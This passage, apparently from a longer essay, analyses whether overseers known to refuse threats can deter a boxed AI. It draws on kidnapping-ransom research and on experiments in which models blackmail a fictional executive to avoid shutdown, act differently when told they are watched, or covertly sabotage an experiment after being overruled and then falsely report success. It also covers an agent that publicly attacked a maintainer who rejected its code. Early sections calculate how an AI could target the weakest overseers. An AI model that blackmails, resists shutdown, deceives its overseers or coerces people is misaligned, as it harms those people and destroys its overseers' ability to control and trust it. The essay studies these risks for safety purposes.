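Requiring two people helps far more if the laboratory names them in advance. If any two of the 50 will do, the AI can look for the two most likely to give in.

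The figure of 0.04% also assumes that the two people's failures are independent, and they may not be. Both may hear the same threat, have had the same training, and fear for the same colleagues. If one threat in a hundred is frightening enough to sway anyone, the chance that both yield is about 1%, or 25 times that figure. A laboratory could reduce this problem by choosing people who work in different places and not letting the AI speak to both.

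A 64% chance of success does not necessarily make the threats worthwhile. If the AI threatens the 50 overseers in turn until one yields, and punishes each refusal, it loses an average of 18.6 per threat and ends about 590 behind, because a 2% chance of gaining 100 doesn't make up for the punishments. If it bluffs instead, it gives up only 1 per threat and ends about 32 ahead. An AI that can identify a weak overseer in advance does even better.

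The 64% also depends on the AI being able to try again after a refusal. If the first person to refuse presses reset, the AI gets one attempt and a 2% chance of success. A rule that everyone must report threats immediately could therefore matter as much as the firmness of any one overseer.

### What an institution can do that a person can't

An institution can make threatening a Gatekeeper less useful by also requiring a colleague in another city to approve the AI's release. A threat against the Gatekeeper puts no direct pressure on that colleague. This may be harsh on the Gatekeeper, who could suffer for a decision he can't make alone.

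The laboratory can also change what its staff lose by giving in. The Gatekeeper in the running example loses 50 by yielding and 200 if the AI punishes him. If the laboratory would also dismiss him and take him to court, and he counts that as a loss of another 200, then he loses 250 by yielding and should refuse for his own sake. The AI could respond with a worse threat, so such a penalty has limits. An institution also outlasts its employees and can publish its record, so it has more reason than any one of them to protect a reputation for refusing.

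However, institutions have their own ways of giving in. The United States has refused concessions to terrorist kidnappers since 1973. Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, traces the policy to a press conference President Nixon gave after gunmen in Khartoum seized two American diplomats and demanded, among other things, the release of Robert Kennedy's assassin. Nixon told reporters that "we cannot do so and we will not do so", and hours later the gunmen killed both Americans and a Belgian official.

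In the 1980s, the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran to get hostages out of Lebanon. Other governments have released prisoners in exchange for Americans, and American families and companies have paid ransoms without government interference. A kidnapper could reasonably conclude that somebody would meet his demands, whatever the US government announced. A laboratory would have a similar problem if its staff always refused but a contractor, an investor or a government department could order them to open the box.

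Jenkins, who has studied hostage-taking for the RAND Corporation on and off since 1972, believes that the American government should not pay ransoms. He has also worked on cases in which private parties paid them. He sees no contradiction, because he thinks a government's duty to destroy kidnapping gangs does not rule out private efforts to save lives. But a ransom is worth the same to kidnappers whether a family or a government pays it.

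### Whether refusing ransom prevents kidnapping

Ransom policy is probably the closest thing to a test of the known-refuser argument on people, because some governments say publicly that they will never pay while others reportedly do. The most favourable evidence comes from Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*. They divided countries into three groups:

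- the United States and the United Kingdom, which say they refuse
- the European Union without the United Kingdom
- ten "concessionaires", including France, Germany, Italy and Spain, whose governments reportedly pay

They used a Bayesian Poisson changepoint model, which assumes that the number of kidnappings in each period varies randomly around an underlying rate and estimates when that rate or its causes changed. They estimated that terrorists' success in winning concessions encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings from 2001 to 2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26% to 57% more over the whole period from 1978 to 2013.

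The groups' practices differed less than their announced policies. According to the paper's figures, as reported by Jenkins, kidnappers won concessions in 10.7% of cases involving Americans after 2001, compared with 23.8% for the concessionaires. Between 1978 and 2000, the American figure was 23.1%, higher than the concessionaires' 20.2%. The paper therefore compares countries that sometimes yield with countries that yield rather more often, and none of them was a known refuser in the strict sense.

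Other researchers have found no such effect. *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?*, from the Washington think tank New America, found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken hostage. Since 2001, terrorists, militants and pirates had taken 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French citizens and 137 Britons. Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton of West Point found that jihadist groups mostly took whoever was within reach. They saw no discernible rise in kidnappings of French citizens, despite France's reputation for paying.

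These findings do not directly contradict those of Brandt and colleagues, who claim only that even more Americans would have been taken hostage if the United States had conceded more often. Americans could be the most frequent victims and still benefit from the policy. But nobody can observe how many kidnappings would have happened under a different policy, and that number is hard to estimate from the existing record.

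### Why the ransom evidence is hard to read

Kidnappings of foreigners are rare. Jenkins counts 356 kidnapped Americans in a terrorism database covering 1970 to 2016, or about eight a year, so one active group can change the figures for a whole decade. The figures also depend on how many of a country's citizens are in dangerous places. Al-Qaeda's kidnappers in North Africa may have taken many French people because many lived or travelled there. Some of the apparent effect of paying ransoms could therefore come from where the kidnappers operated.

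A government's stated policy is also a poor measure of whether kidnappers expect to get paid. Officials may disguise payments, and private payments may go unrecorded. Jenkins notes that some kidnappers may not know American policy, and others may know it but not believe it. In either case, the kidnappers don't know that the target will refuse.

He thinks the most important problem is that many kidnappers don't care about the policy. They may want publicity, a shield against bombing, or an excuse to kill somebody and blame an obstinate government. Carrying out the threat then gets them something they want, so refusing no longer makes the kidnapping a loss. Uruguay refused concessions in the early 1970s, but its guerrillas kept kidnapping people, often without making demands.

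The evidence that yielding encourages demands is somewhat stronger. After Brazil released 15 prisoners in 1969 to free the American ambassador, kidnappers seized other diplomats and demanded more prisoners in return. Brazil released 40 for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss one. In Argentina, the government took a hard line, so guerrillas turned to companies that would pay, and their demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. The government's refusal seems to have moved the threats elsewhere without ending them.

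Refusal can also be deadly for the people already held. Jihadist groups killed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of other Western hostages, according to Loertscher and Milton. Taking the largest estimate from Brandt and colleagues at face value, a country that concedes might have 187 citizens kidnapped for every 100 from a country that refuses. At those death rates, the conceding country would lose about 22 people and the refusing country 47. This comparison is rough because it combines different sets of cases, and Jenkins attributes much of the killing to hostility towards the United States. But it shows that a policy can reduce kidnappings and still increase deaths.

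A government may have good reasons to refuse hostage-takers' demands even if refusing deters nobody. Ransoms pay for weapons, and released prisoners may kill again, so the loss from yielding is much larger than the ransom itself.

Banning payments does not guarantee deterrence either. Italy and Colombia outlawed ransoms for a time with little apparent effect. A ban on paying ransomware gangs, which lock an organisation's files and sell the key, would face the same difficulty. If a gang attacks every system it can break into, an organisation that cannot pay may still lose its files.

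Jenkins concludes that catching kidnappers and destroying their gangs reduces kidnapping more than any policy on concessions. Families in the United States routinely paid ransoms, but kidnappers ran a high risk of prison, and the crime stayed uncommon. A Gatekeeper's nearest equivalent to arresting the kidnapper is pressing the reset button. An AI may choose not to make a threat that would get it shut down, even if some overseers would yield.

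### Tests in which AI systems blackmail people

In 2025, Anthropic published experiments in which language models, working as assistants inside fictional companies, could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. In the best-known scenario, the model learns from company email that Kyle, a fictional executive, plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The researchers then see whether the model uses the affair against him.

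Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a follow-up from May 2026, reports a blackmail rate of up to 96% for Claude Opus 4 on these tests and zero for every Claude model since Haiku 4.5. An independent rerun, *From 8B to Frontier*, tested 22 models from nine developers, with 100 runs per condition. The table shows how often some of these models blackmailed Kyle, first without special instructions and then with an instruction not to jeopardise human safety.

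| Model | No special instructions | Safety instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 95% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 64% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 94% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 85% |

The large differences between models matter more than any average. If a Gatekeeper knows only that he is dealing with a modern language model, he can't reliably predict whether it will threaten him.

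Anthropic thinks the blackmail came mostly from behavior the models had learned before their safety training, and that this training failed to remove it. The safety training at the time was mainly ordinary chat and did not include tool use. Training a model on examples of an assistant behaving well in situations similar to the test reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the assistant's values, the rate fell to 3%. Training on advice to users facing ethical dilemmas worked equally well with far less data, even though the AI in those examples was not itself under threat.

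A model trained in this way may refrain from blackmail whatever it expects the target to do. It is safer than an AI that refrains only because blackmail would fail, since its restraint does not depend on the Gatekeeper being a known refuser. But the training can also lower the blackmail rate without changing the model's behaviour more generally. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on similar scenarios, yet it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models in situations far from its training.

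Experiments also differ in what they count as blackmail. The grading instructions in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) require the model to contact the person and imply that it will leak his secret unless he complies. Reporting him to somebody else does not count. *Thought Branches* (2025) sorts replies into six categories and separates explicit blackmail from veiled threats, in which the model hints at what it knows without stating a condition. *From 8B to Frontier* counted a message from Gemma 3 12B as blackmail when it mentioned Kyle's wife and alluded to the affair but never stated a threat. A stricter grader might have given that model a lower score.

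### What the tests leave open

The scenario gives the model few alternatives. The technology site Notebookcheck reported that in an earlier Anthropic test, Claude Opus 4 preferred ethical routes, such as appealing politely to managers, but resorted to blackmail in about four out of five runs when the testers removed those routes. Real deployments rarely force such a choice, so a high rate in the test does not mean the model often blackmails people in ordinary use.

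A low rate may also be misleading, because the model may realise it is being tested. In *From 8B to Frontier*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the scenario as a manipulation in all 100 runs. One reader suggested that this awareness might explain the newest models' very low rates, and the reply agreed that a more realistic version would be worth trying. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on LessWrong, argues that Anthropic underestimated this kind of awareness in a later model. It also objects that the AI graders were mostly from the same family as the model they graded, so they might share its blind spots.

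Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures does not prove a model is reliable across settings.

*From 8B to Frontier* also varied whether the model was told that people would review its actions. GPT-4.1 blackmailed Kyle in 71% of runs when told that a compliance team would do so, and in 95% when told that no human would. DeepSeek V3.2 hardly changed, at 94% and 98%. The experiment could not show whether the models that responded were avoiding detection or treating the mention of a compliance team as a cue to behave well.

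Watching the model is different from refusing its threats, and the experiment did not vary whether Kyle was known to refuse. A direct test of the argument would change only his record. In one version, the model would read that he had once ignored a blackmailer and reported him to the police, and in another that he had paid. If the model weighs consequences, it should threaten the Kyle who had paid much more often. A third version would need to mention the police without saying how Kyle had responded, in case the word alone made the model more careful.

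Kyle's situation would be a hard test for the argument, because a model that expects to be shut down has little to lose by exposing him. Even if Kyle's record lowered the model's estimate of his chance of yielding from 50% to 5%, that would still exceed the running example's 1% break-even chance for a model that loses nothing by punishing.

### An AI that works around a refusal

A target's refusal might also lead an AI to try something other than a threat. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, describe a simulation in which an AI agent on a research team at an AI company has objected to an experiment on ethical grounds. The project lead has told it that the decision is final and restricted its right to post about the matter.

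In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that openly cancelling the job would achieve nothing, because the team would restart it. It secretly altered the experiment to have no effect, then reported success. It admitted this only when the project lead asked direct questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs, 11 of them covertly. The other eleven models interfered covertly in only one of 220 runs, although many of them intervened openly.

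The team was close to being a known refuser, and the AI correctly saw that pressure would fail, so it deceived them instead. Yudkowsky had allowed for such a change of tactics in his reply to Armstrong. Being known to refuse threats does not protect an overseer from an AI that can get what it wants without the overseer's consent.

These results need some caution. Lynch and colleagues were deliberately searching for failures and adjusted the scenario against particular models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the rates are not a fair ranking. Gemini also remarked in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test. The researchers did not compare a firm team with one that might have changed its mind, so we cannot tell from the simulation whether firmness caused the deception.

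### How language models answer decision problems

Whether a known refuser can deter a language model depends partly on how the model reasons about predictions. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) includes multiple-choice questions based on Newcomb's problem and similar cases. One is about what an agent should do in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Another is about whether waking up late causes heart attacks if a gene causes both. Like XOR Blackmail, this case separates evidence of an outcome from influence over it.

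In a third question, Alice is about to face Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and can buy a sleep mask. The mask might be valuable to her if she follows evidential decision theory (EDT). Without it, she would take both boxes on seeing the million dollars, so the predictor will have left the million out. If she can't see the money, she will leave the thousand behind, because doing so is good evidence that the other box is full. A Gatekeeper has the same reason to decline to look at proof that the AI has committed itself.

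The paper measures how similarly two models think by counting how often they give the same answers to these questions. Two models choosing at random would agree about 34% of the time. The broader finding, given in the subtitle, is that signals of similarity can induce cooperation. That would make sense for an agent that sees its own choice as evidence about what a similar agent will do. However, a model could also cooperate with similar models because it has learned that people favour their own group.

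Agreement between two models does not show that either is right, and a model's quiz answers may not match its behaviour. A model might correctly explain why nobody should threaten a known refuser and still send Kyle a threatening email. The evidence on models as targets of threats is similarly limited. Some models refused every threat in the early trials by Oesterheld and colleagues, but it is unclear whether even these models were using the argument for ignoring threats, which depends on whether the threatener can foresee the target's response.

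### An attack that came without a threat

In February 2026, an AI agent publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its code. The volunteer, Scott Shambaugh, helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python tool for drawing charts. The programmer Simon Willison reported on his blog on 12 February that a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun had offered the project a small improvement to its code, and Shambaugh had closed the request (Willison, 2026). The agent replied with a link to a blog post that accused him of prejudice.

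The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw, software that gives a language model broad permissions to act on its own. In its post, the agent complained that Shambaugh had rejected the code because he had decided AI agents were not welcome. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes the post as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code. He estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side. Ars Technica then published an article about the affair containing quotations that an AI had made up and attributed to him, and later withdrew the article.

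It is unclear how much of this the agent decided for itself. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* calls it an "alleged AI agent" and notes that people have passed off their own activity as the work of agents before. Shambaugh was confident that an AI had written and uploaded the text, but thought it "entirely possible" that a human had told it to. Nobody had claimed ownership of the agent when he wrote this, though he later published a post called *The Operator Came Forward*.

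Shambaugh also considered that the operator might have told the agent in advance to retaliate against anyone who crossed it. Such an instruction could go in the "soul document", a file that describes an OpenClaw agent's personality. This would commit the agent to punishing every refusal, much like the blackmailer's program in Mechanical Blackmail. The difference is that an anonymous operator loses almost nothing when an agent publishes an insulting post.

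The agent does not seem to have threatened Shambaugh before he closed the request, so he had no threat to ignore. Under the grading rule in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, the agent's post would probably not count as blackmail. Lynch and colleagues nevertheless describe it as an attempt to coerce him into reversing his decision. If they are right, the agent was using the harm to make a demand, as an AI does when it starts torturing copies and then offers to stop. Giving in might have ended the attack, but it would have taught other agents, and the people who run them, that such posts work.

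Matplotlib's policy already required a human to take part in any new contribution. The agent may not have known this, but the policy did not stop it from submitting the code or attacking the person who rejected it. An agent can make the same attempt on thousands of projects at very little expense, and it needs only a few maintainers who will accept its code to avoid an argument. It will then attack the maintainers who refuse, as happened to Shambaugh, unless publishing the attack would make the agent or its operator lose something they want to keep.
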